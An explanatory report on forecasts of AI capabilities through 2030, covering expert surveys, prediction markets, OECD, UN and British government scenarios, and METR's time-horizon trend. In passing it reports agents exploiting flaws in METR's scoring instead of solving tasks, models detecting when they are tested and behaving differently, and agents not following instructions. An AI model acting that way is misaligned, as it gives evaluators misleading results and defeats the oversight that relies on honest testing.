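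On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for the Mythos preview, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. That already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of 2026 and nearly reached the experts'. Most panellists probably answered before they could have seen the result. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings. Even if each doubling took six months, AI would get there in early 2027, so the superforecasters' 2028 looks more plausible than the experts' 2030, and both may prove too late.

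An 80% horizon of eight hours would have to double more than four times to reach the month-long software project. An agent could reach that length much sooner if it had to finish such projects only half the time.

LEAP's later waves have focused more on the consequences of AI than on when it will reach these milestones. Wave 9, presented in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime, the weakening of democracy and government restrictions on new models. In Wave 10, panellists considered the possible benefits of rapid progress. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists more than a million fewer deaths from disease and a ten-year rise in life expectancy among the possibilities. These forecasts are conditional on rapid progress and don't predict that it will happen. An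 earlier wave, covered in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, dealt with AI's effect on its own development.

### Three scenarios for 2030

LEAP's most quoted result about 2030 comes from a first-wave question that described three possible worlds. The descriptions cover what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. To count as capable, a system has to do the work about as reliably as a professional, and its computing can't cost more than a professional's pay for the same amount of time.

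In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can complete about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, resolve most customer complaints, and plan and book a family holiday. It writes good literature reviews but seldom solves a hard scientific problem in a new way. Robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though they are slow and occasionally need help.

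In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every human software engineer, writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, finds new cancer cures by itself, and finishes years of research in days or weeks. An agent could certainly complete a month-long software project in this scenario, but probably couldn't in the slow one. The moderate scenario falls between the two.

The institute originally announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one, leaving 49% for the moderate one. The institute had not asked experts how likely extremely powerful AI was by 2030, though many readers interpreted the 23% that way.

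### What does the 23% mean?

The question was what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for progress by then. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that a forecast of a scenario's vote share is not the probability of that scenario. If a pollster expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, the candidate may be almost certain to win, rather than 55% likely to.

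Suppose that three panellists, Dora, Emil and Fay, have different views about rapid progress and about how well the panel will recognise it.

| Panellist | Believed chance of rapid progress | Votes for "rapid" if it happens | Votes for "rapid" if it doesn't | Average share of votes expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 20% | 75% | 10% | 23% |
| Emil | 10% | 50% | 20% | 23% |
| Fay | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

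For Dora, the calculation is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 10% = 15% + 8% = 23%. All three would give the same answer, although Fay thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as Emil does. A reader who sees only the 23% can't tell which of these views a panellist holds.

The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. The institute used squared-error scoring, which rewards panellists for giving the average share they expect, as the blogger titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. If the penalty were simply the size of the error, Dora would do better to answer 10%, because she thinks there is an 80% chance that the share will be exactly that. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey.

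Respondents might have answered any of three different questions, as titotal shows: how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice, or what share of the panel will choose it. The full question was three and a half pages long, mostly because of the scenario descriptions, and didn't repeat at the end what people had to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, later admitted that he had misunderstood it. The published average therefore probably mixes answers to different questions.

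If everyone answered the question as written, the 23% might well overstate how likely they thought rapid progress was. For example, if each panellist expected one voter in ten to misjudge the outcome, whichever way it went, an expected share of 23% would correspond to a probability of about 16%. But some panellists may have given their own probability instead, so there is no reliable way to correct the figure.

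The institute defended the design but changed its description of the result. According to titotal, the team wanted a question it could score even if people in 2030 still disagree about how fast progress has been. Ezra Karger, a co-author, added that asking about the panel's verdict helps with stubborn forecasters, because someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give an honest estimate of what everyone else will say. Karger also argued that the problem doesn't affect the paper's main findings, since each rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted that the criticism applies to only one of 18 questions. In December 2025, the institute corrected the paper to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

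The defence is a reason to ask about votes, but not to ask only about votes. The institute could also have asked for each person's own probability, as titotal recommends, and scored only the question about the panel. The AGI question in Wave 8 also relies on the panel's verdict, but it is better because it asks directly for the probability that a majority will agree, so the 80% really is a probability.

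### Is the slow scenario slow enough?

Bouchard objected mainly to the choice of scenarios. Panellists had no option for AI that hardly improved, and she thought the slow scenario was already close to AGI. She worried that calling such a world "slow" would make people treat it as the minimum and so raise all their forecasts. She put the chance of reaching even the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand.

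Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, replied that panellists had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less progress could still choose "slow". He also argued that if panellists had found the slow scenario very demanding, they would have given it much more than 28%. Connacher Murphy, the paper's lead author, said some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

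Bouchard is right that the answers to one version of a question can't show whether its wording influenced people. To find out, the institute would need to give some panellists a version with a lower option and compare the results. In the AI Impacts surveys, asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moved the forecast date by decades, so such effects can be large.

For software, the evidence since then favours Murphy and Tereick's view of how demanding the slow scenario is. In May 2026, the Mythos preview completed three-hour tasks 80% of the time. It should manage well over half of eight-hour tasks if its success rate falls with task length as slowly as METR has found for other models. Freelance jobs are often less clearly specified than METR's tasks, but this part of the scenario can no longer be called close to AGI. The household robots better support Bouchard's view. She noted in late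 2025 that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. A world with superb software agents and clumsy robots would be hard to place in any of the three scenarios, and panellists in 2030 may disagree about it for that reason alone.

### Metaculus

Anyone can submit forecasts to Metaculus, which combines them into a community forecast. Its two best-known AI questions set very different standards. In February 2026, about 1,800 participants expected "weakly general AI" in February 2028 and "general AI" in July 2033, according to the newsletter *Futures of Intelligence* (2026).

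To count as weakly general AI, a system must pass a text-based Turing test, work out what pronouns refer to in test questions, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from limited play. Language models can probably do most of this already, but the question requires one system to do all of it. To count as general AI, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it, score highly on exams in many subjects and on programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from instructions.

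Neither definition covers running a project for a month or replacing workers at a reasonable price. An agent could do excellent office work long before a robot could build the car. A system could also pass all the tests but fail at the open-ended parts of many professions, which would rule it out under LEAP's definition.

TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, which suggests roughly 30% by the end of 2030. In 2020, their median forecast was about 50 years away. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave a 40% chance in January 2026 that OpenAI would achieve AGI by 2030. LEAP's experts, using their stricter definition of AGI, gave about a 20% chance by 2039.

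### Superforecasters and Sentinel

Forecasters with excellent records also disagree about when AGI will arrive. *Futures of Intelligence* describes a panel of 43 superforecasters who gave a 12% chance of AGI by 2043 and 40% by 2070. LEAP's superforecasters gave about a 40% chance by 2047, though they may have defined AGI differently. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters who have studied AI in more depth, gave about a 28% chance by 2030, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

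Samotsvety's members may expect AGI sooner because they know more about AI, or because people who expect it soon are more likely to study it. These forecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions about current events over short periods, and 80,000 Hours points out that this skill may not carry over to a radically new technology many years ahead. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months by more than AI experts did.

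The most recent forecast also has one of the earliest predicted dates. Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for signs of global catastrophe, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that forecasters were moving their dates earlier and connected the shift with AI's growing role in speeding up research. Superhuman AI usually means a system that surpasses the best humans at practically all intellectual work, a higher standard than most definitions of AGI. Sentinel nevertheless expects it about five years before Metaculus forecasters expected general AI, and about two decades before the median date from LEAP's experts. The different definitions can't explain this gap, since a stricter standard should produce a later date. Some of it may come from timing, because the Metaculus and LEAP forecasts were made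 at least six months earlier and AI improved quickly in between.

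## What do international and government reports say about 2030?

Governments and international organisations rarely publish a date for AGI or a probability for what AI will be able to do by 2030. Most of them describe several possible futures and advise policymakers to prepare for all of them. The most detailed set comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026) concludes that AI's abilities in 2030 could be anywhere from roughly their 2025 level to surpassing people's at almost everything. The OECD offers these scenarios as a baseline for analysing future developments, but they appear in a working paper and don't represent its official view.

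### How the OECD built its scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research literature, interviewed nine experts in computer science and robotics, and extrapolated existing trends. They asked each expert what the best AI systems would reliably do in 2030, what they would still fail at, and how much human help they would need. A larger OECD expert group then reviewed the draft scenarios. The evidence runs only to October 2025.

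The scenarios all use the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, a trial scale that compares AI with people on nine abilities. Level 5 is roughly human. In mid-2025 the OECD rated the best systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every ability. For agents, perhaps the most important ability is metacognition, which covers checking one's own reasoning and knowing what one doesn't know, because an agent that can't notice its own mistakes will go further and further wrong on a long task.

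| Ability | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
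| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If progress stalls, the agents of 2030 are much like those of 2025, though companies have made them easier to use. They handle short, clearly defined tasks, but people must write detailed instructions and check the results. Progress could stall if larger models and more training in step-by-step reasoning stopped producing gains and nobody found a new method. A collapse in investment could have the same effect. Hobbs and colleagues compare this scenario to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

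In the second scenario, progress continues more slowly. Agents can do well-defined computer work that would take a person hours or days, but people still set the tasks and review important decisions. Developers keep making models larger, but each increase brings less improvement, and investors become more cautious. Training in reasoning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and in this scenario the skills transfer poorly to other work.

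If progress continues at its recent pace, agents can do many entirely digital professional tasks that would take a person about a month. People set the goals and limits, and the agent works out the rest, including whom to contact. An agent in this scenario could probably complete the month-long software project. Developers would have to keep increasing computing power, which Hobbs and colleagues think is feasible until about 2030, and at least partly solve continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills after training. Current models mostly can't do this, so an agent may repeat a mistake in its tenth week that someone corrected in its first.

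In the fourth scenario, progress accelerates and AI matches or surpasses people at almost all cognitive work. Agents pursue broad goals for as long as necessary and revise them when circumstances change. Robots do complicated jobs outside factories but are usually still worse than people. This would require continued gains from scale, new breakthroughs, and growing help from AI in developing better AI.

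Progress might also be less even than these four scenarios assume, so each has two variations. In "Digital-Only AI", a variation on continued progress, agents become excellent at office work while robots stay at level 2. This resembles the world of superb software agents and clumsy robots that fits none of LEAP's three scenarios. Another variation is AGI, which Hobbs and colleagues define as AI at least as capable as humans on all nine indicators. Their definition therefore includes physical skill, unlike the Forecasting Research Institute's.

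### The OECD's scenarios in hours

Hobbs and colleagues also estimated an agent's time horizon in mid-2030, meaning the length of software task it would complete half the time. They started from GPT-5's time horizon, which they give as 217 minutes in one place and 137 in another. The 137-minute figure agrees with METR's estimate of a little over two hours and is consistent with the paper's own results.

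| Scenario | Assumption | Software horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | The horizon doubles once, then stops growing | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Continues | One doubling every seven months | 24 days |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month |

Each day here is 24 hours, because Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, which includes nights and weekends. The 24 days are 576 hours, or nearly three and a half months of full-time work at METR's 167 hours a month. The two days in the slow scenario are six eight-hour working days, so reading the figures as working days would underestimate them about threefold. However, the description of continued progress has agents completing month-long tasks with high reliability, whereas they would still fail half of the tasks that take 24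 days.

The extrapolations for other skills are shakier. In 2025, agents that operated a computer by looking at its screen had a horizon of under two minutes. Extending the trend takes them past a month by 2030, but only if the same rate of growth holds over an enormous range. The date of the fourth scenario also depends heavily on a guess that each doubling will be 10% faster than the last, a figure Hobbs and colleagues call relatively arbitrary. They calculate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 with a 30% speed-up, in 2034 with 3%, and in 2037 with none.

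AI had already passed the paper's figure for stalled progress when it was published in February 2026, since Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours. Progress could still stall, and Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI might advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau. But that plateau would be well above the one in their first scenario. A government that used that scenario as its cautious case would be planning for agents weaker than those already on sale.

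Hobbs and colleagues judged the evidence too weak to rule out any of the four scenarios or their variations, though a scenario that can't be ruled out might still be very unlikely. The experts they interviewed expected performance in 2030 to match the slow and continued-progress scenarios, but all of them considered a wide range plausible. Some thought superintelligence possible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

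### The International AI Safety Report

The OECD's scenarios also appear in the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on advanced AI that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government commissioned the report, according to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026), and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. More than 100 experts gave guidance on the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, including China but not the United States, nominated advisers, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The advisers gave technical feedback, but the writers had the final decision, so a country's involvement doesn't mean its government agrees with the findings.

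Bengio and colleagues shortened the OECD's scenarios and left out the indicator levels. They compare AI to a useful assistant in the slow scenario, an expert collaborator under continued progress, and a human remote worker under accelerated progress. They write that experts have little consensus on which path is most likely, but don't mention that the OECD's interviewees mostly expected one of the two middle paths.

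Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI agents could not yet reliably automate long or complex work. The best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks of just over two hours, and 80% of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Agents often lost track of their progress on longer tasks, and a pop-up advertisement could derail a whole job. If the length of the tasks that agents complete 80% of the time kept doubling every seven months, it would reach several hours by 2027 or 2028 and several days by the end of the decade.

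They gave two reasons for discounting even that projection. An 80% success rate is probably too low for many professional uses, and the test tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as incomplete information and coordinating with others. Both points still hold, but the projected dates now look too late because the Mythos preview's 80% horizon passed three hours in May 2026, at least half a year before the earliest of them.

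The uncertainty extends to computing power. In their summary, Bengio and colleagues write that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, but in the main text they write that it would grow about 3,000-fold if the current trend continued. At the fivefold yearly growth they cite, the first figure is three years of growth and the second is five.

Bengio and his co-writers published two updates between the first edition of their report, in January 2025, and the second. They explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, that the field was moving too fast for one report a year. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources republished the first update as *First key update* (2025).

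### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists and other experts in 2025, with Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, in July 2026. Its task is to document where scientists agree and disagree, without recommending policies.

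The panel found that progress was rapid and, in some areas, speeding up. It cited research in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had used only the seven-month figure. If task length doubled every seven months, it would grow about 200-fold from mid-2026 to the end of 2030, compared with more than 10,000-fold if it doubled every four months. The panel itself concluded only that, if the trend continues, agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks.

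FrontierMath results show how quickly these assessments become outdated. Bengio and colleagues cited expert forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute that scores would reach 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030, but according to the UN panel, the best score had already reached 88% in 2026.

The panel also explained why such scores are becoming less informative. Models may have memorised answers from their training data. They also get nearly everything right on a growing number of tests, so those tests can't distinguish a very good model from a better one. Some models detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. Agents are even harder to assess, because researchers must judge what an agent does over a long task with real tools, and methods for this are at an early stage. The panel warned that nobody can scientifically guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions, and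 that evidence of agents not following theirs is growing.

The panel says policymakers face a dilemma because by the time they have good evidence, it may be too late to act on it. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

The OECD, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel broadly agree, but their assessments are not independent. The OECD interviewed nine experts. One was Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and six others are among the report's senior advisers. All three assessments also use the growth in task length as evidence, so a flaw in that measure would affect them all.

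### Britain's scenarios

The British scenarios focus more on how AI affects a country. The Government Office for Science prepared them with the department responsible for technology and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Officials built five scenarios from six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many workers it displaces, and how far countries cooperate.

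| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | What happens in Britain and the world |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Few organisations adopt AI widely, and the economy gains little |
| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Adoption is significant, many workers lose their jobs, and security measures struggle to contain harms |
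| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work, new jobs appear, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | AI replaces people in most tasks, and the profits go largely overseas |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Growth is substantial, but many people lose their jobs and AI systems that don't share human goals pose severe risks |

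The first four scenarios form two pairs, and within each pair AI has the same abilities but different consequences. In both "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI can do most of the mental work that most people can do. In "Augmented Growth", an accountant might supervise several agents and take on more clients, while in "Transformation Economy" her firm might need far fewer accountants. Even an accurate forecast of AI's abilities would not be enough to predict which of these outcomes will occur. The scenarios also assume that the British government does nothing new, so that departments can test their own policies against them.

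The office developed its first set in 2023 but published it only in 2025. For the new set, officials kept most of the original framework and rewrote the evidence behind it. The first set treated worker displacement as part of adoption, but a country can use AI widely without losing many jobs, so officials made displacement a separate uncertainty. They also moved limits such as shortages of computing power and data into the uncertainty about capability, and renamed "safety" to "security".

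AI had changed far more than the framework. The office cites METR figures that put the 50% time horizon at about four minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. Newer models have since passed the 12-hour baseline. This affects the British scenarios less than the OECD's, because the office deliberately described AI in 2030 by the kinds of work where people still have an advantage, rather than by test results that would soon be out of date.

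The OECD includes a scenario in which AI progress stops, but the Government Office for Science expects AI to become more capable in every scenario it considers. It argues that even if new models improved much more slowly, companies could still find better ways to build existing ones into useful products.

### A study that gives probabilities

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues in the MIT FutureTech research group covers much the same period but includes numerical estimates. The experts rated the severity of the 24 risks and estimated the probability that each would cause a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030. Examples of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy.

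Assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The average for dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at designing weapons, was 21.5%. When the experts instead assumed that governments and companies would take practical precautions, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

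Because these are numbers, one can check whether they make sense together. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The risks aren't independent. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so the combined chance implied by the experts' answers is probably lower than 85%. But it can't be below the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. Either these experts expected a very dangerous five years, or some of them gave high figures because they judged each risk separately and the financial threshold was fairly low, since a $100 billion loss is far less terrible than a million deaths.

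The percentages summarise what the experts believed, and Saeri and colleagues advise against treating them as measured frequencies. Small changes to the definitions could have moved some risks above or below the 10% threshold.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The Government Office for Science argues that nobody knows enough about AI in 2030 to calculate useful probabilities, and that collecting more data won't change that. On this view, a government should look for policies that work in every scenario. For example, training officials to check the work of AI agents would be useful whether those agents could manage a two-day task or a two-month one. Scenarios can also make officials consider possibilities they would otherwise dismiss.

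The difficulty comes with policies that are worth their cost in only some futures. Suppose that a retraining programme costs £2 billion and would save £10 billion if AI displaced a large share of office workers by 2030, but would save nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability of such displacement, *C* the cost and *B* the benefit, the programme is worthwhile on average when

*p* > *C*/*B*

which here means a probability above 20%. A minister who has only the five scenarios can see that large-scale displacement is plausible, but not whether its probability is 5% or 50%. She still has to decide, so she will use a probability of her own, perhaps without noticing.

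A reader might well treat the scenarios as equally likely, since they all get about the same space. The OECD's set would then imply a 25% chance of accelerating progress and a 50% chance that progress slows or stalls. The British set would imply a 20% chance of a take-off and a 40% chance of a slowdown. These percentages depend only on how many scenarios of each kind the organisers chose to write. The experts who voted on the first British set were choosing the most informative scenarios rather than the most likely ones.

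Organisers also have to make some judgement about likelihood when they choose which futures to include. The Government Office for Science left out a complete stall in AI progress and wrote that AI will keep improving, while the OECD treated a stall as one of its four main possibilities. Stating these judgements as rough probabilities would let readers see them and disagree.

A precise probability could also mislead people. Nine OECD interviews could not support a figure such as 17%, and the dispute over LEAP's 23% showed how easily readers misunderstand a number when the question behind it is complicated. Probabilities are also poorly suited to complete scenarios, which combine many details. If each of Britain's six uncertainties had two equally likely and independent outcomes, each combination would have a probability of 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. Every scenario would then look too unlikely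 to consider, even though one of the 64 combinations must happen.

It would be more useful to give rough probability ranges for the three levels of capability behind the British scenarios, and no numbers for the economic and political details. A department could then prepare mainly for the more likely levels while checking that its plans would survive the others. Saeri and colleagues did something similar when they asked for probabilities under two assumptions about precautions. Bengio and colleagues did this in part, citing experts' numerical forecasts alongside the OECD's scenarios but giving no probabilities for the scenarios themselves.

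## What do current trends imply if they continue to 2030?

Another way to forecast 2030 is to measure how fast AI has been improving and assume that pace continues. For autonomous systems, people usually extend METR's trend in time horizons. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI companies competing over their scores on METR's chart while investors search it for signs of a slowdown. METR is a nonprofit funded mostly by philanthropies, and it receives free computing credits but no money from the AI companies.

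If the trend continues, by the end of 2030 agents will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person between 2 and 170 years. The range is wide because METR has published two growth rates, one for the years since 2019 and a faster one for the recent past.

### How METR turns timed tasks into a trend

METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays contractors to do them as quickly as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long. When METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who were checking the task for errors.

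An agent then tries every task six times, and a program scores the results. METR's staff review suspicious runs by hand, because agents sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the problem. Testing one model takes at least a week or two. METR fits the success curve to the results to get the model's horizon.

Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a trend. If the horizon is *H*₀ today and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be

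*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which used 170 tasks and found a doubling time of about seven months. METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola, but both fit much worse than an exponential. It doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth, so the data can't show whether there is a ceiling or where it might be.

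### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

In March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes. GPT-5 passed two hours that August, Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five in December, and by February 2026 the record was about 12 hours. In May, the Mythos preview reached at least 16 hours, above which METR considered its tests unreliable. For the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added harder tasks and found that public models reach up to 27 hours when a computer can check the answer. They estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

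The increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours took 20 months and is about five doublings, or one every four months. The 3.6-month estimate therefore doesn't depend on one exceptional model.

The choice of tasks has a large effect on the estimated trend, though. In January, METR (2026) expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the trend. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though most of the models in the data were the same. A 27-hour horizon would grow to seven working years by the end of 2030 if it doubled every 165 days, and to 36 working years if it doubled every 131 days.

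METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although it may rest on only one or two people's attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for that uncertainty and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less reliable. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. A consistent error would shift all the horizons by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had given its hardest tasks to its best contractors, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

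Equal percentage increases in the time horizon may also not reflect equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. A model's horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This probably exaggerated progress in 2024, when the best models were moving through the easier range. The objection applies less to growth since March 2025, because Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length above 30 minutes.

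### Extending the trend to the end of 2030

The end of 2030 is 49 months after the November update. In the table, the horizon starts at 27 hours, and a working year is 2,000 hours. The last column shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, the length of the month-long software project.

| Doubling time | Doublings by end of 2030 | Horizon at end of 2030 | In working time | Month-long task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
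| 3.6 months | 13.6 | 340,000 hours | 170 years | September 2027 |
| 5 months | 9.8 | 24,000 hours | 12 years | December 2027 |
| 7 months | 7 | 3,500 hours | 1.7 years | Mid-2028 |
| 12 months | 4.1 | 460 hours | 2.7 months | Mid-2029 |

The 3.6-month and seven-month doubling times both come from METR's data, yet they give horizons for 2030 that differ a hundredfold. If the true doubling time were 10% shorter than 3.6 months, the 2030 horizon would be about 480 working years, and if it were 10% longer, about 70. So although ErnestScribbler's result is reassuring about the past, it still leaves the 2030 forecast uncertain by a factor of nearly seven.

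The date for the month-long project depends much less on the doubling time, because it is fewer than three doublings away. The two METR rates put it nine months apart. The horizon would stay below a month until the end of 2030 only if the doubling time lengthened to more than 18 months, about five times the current estimate. It is therefore fairly safe to forecast that in 2030 an agent will be able to finish month-long projects half the time, on tasks like METR's. Most of the doubt is about whether success on those tasks carries over to real work.

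METR (2026) designed a role-playing game for its staff in March to imagine working with agents at roughly this level, with a horizon of 200 hours. The agents in the game were excellent at work with checkable results but only decent at messier work, and they wrote as well as a junior employee with the relevant background. At METR's two growth rates, AI would reach a 200-hour horizon between autumn 2027 and summer 2028.

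### What would a 170-year task be?

No one person can do a task that takes 170 working years, so METR couldn't time anyone doing it. Forty people could do that much work in a little over four years, but they would divide it up, and METR excludes work that can easily be split into independent pieces. How long such a project takes also depends heavily on how well its managers organise people, which is separate from how difficult the work is.

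Testing an agent would be just as impractical. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. An agent working day and night at five times a person's speed would need almost eight years for one attempt at a 340,000-hour task. If it started at the end of 2030, when the trend reaches that length, it wouldn't finish until 2038, unless agents became much faster or shared the work.

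The measure also stops working at some point. If an AI system became at least as good as people at projects of every length, there might be no length at which its success rate fell to 50%, and its horizon would be infinite. A projection of 340,000 hours is best understood as a sign that the scale will have broken down by then, not as a forecast of an agent that can do 170-year projects but not 200-year ones. The 3,500-hour projection is easier to interpret, since one person can spend 1.7 years on a single program, but METR would still find it very expensive to test. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would take 350,000 hours of skilled work.

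### Real work is messier than the tests

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success, which most jobs lack. People use METR's chart to argue that AI may soon replace many office workers, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises it for relying on such unrealistic tasks. METR largely agrees about the tasks. It says even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs, and its research found that agents do worse on messier tasks. They also do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs a few tests on it. For example, code can pass every test and still be too badly organised for a company to use.

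METR's main defence is that AI shows similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, though from very different starting points. If AI is ten times worse at some kind of work but improves at the same rate, it is a little over three doublings behind. Messiness would then delay the forecasts by one year if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or by nearly two years if it is seven months, but would not invalidate them.

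This defence fails if AI improves more slowly at messy work, and there is some evidence that it does. The research group Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures and found it on three, which mostly covered programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those subjects, so companies can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a test of unusual machine-learning problems that the models had to solve without tools, though it had too little data to be sure.

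Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgement in their November update. Newsroom America reported that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are getting better at tasks that are hard to score, but METR doesn't have a long enough record to fit a doubling time for those tasks.

### Few long tasks, and companies train on similar ones

A handful of tasks can determine a leading model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for late-2025 models, so solving one or two more would raise a model's horizon considerably. Many of these tasks were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, which AI companies were already training their models to do. A company could raise its model's horizon by buying or generating more training problems of the same kind, but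 the model might improve much less at other tasks.

METR keeps some of its tasks private and requires companies not to retain data from its tests, which makes it harder for a model to memorise the answers. It can't stop companies from training on similar problems, and they have good commercial reasons to do so. The January expansion raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, but those soon became too easy for the models as well. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the record-holder in February 2026. METR acknowledged in March that its ranges were very wide, and that the choice of tasks added more uncertainty than any choice in the analysis.

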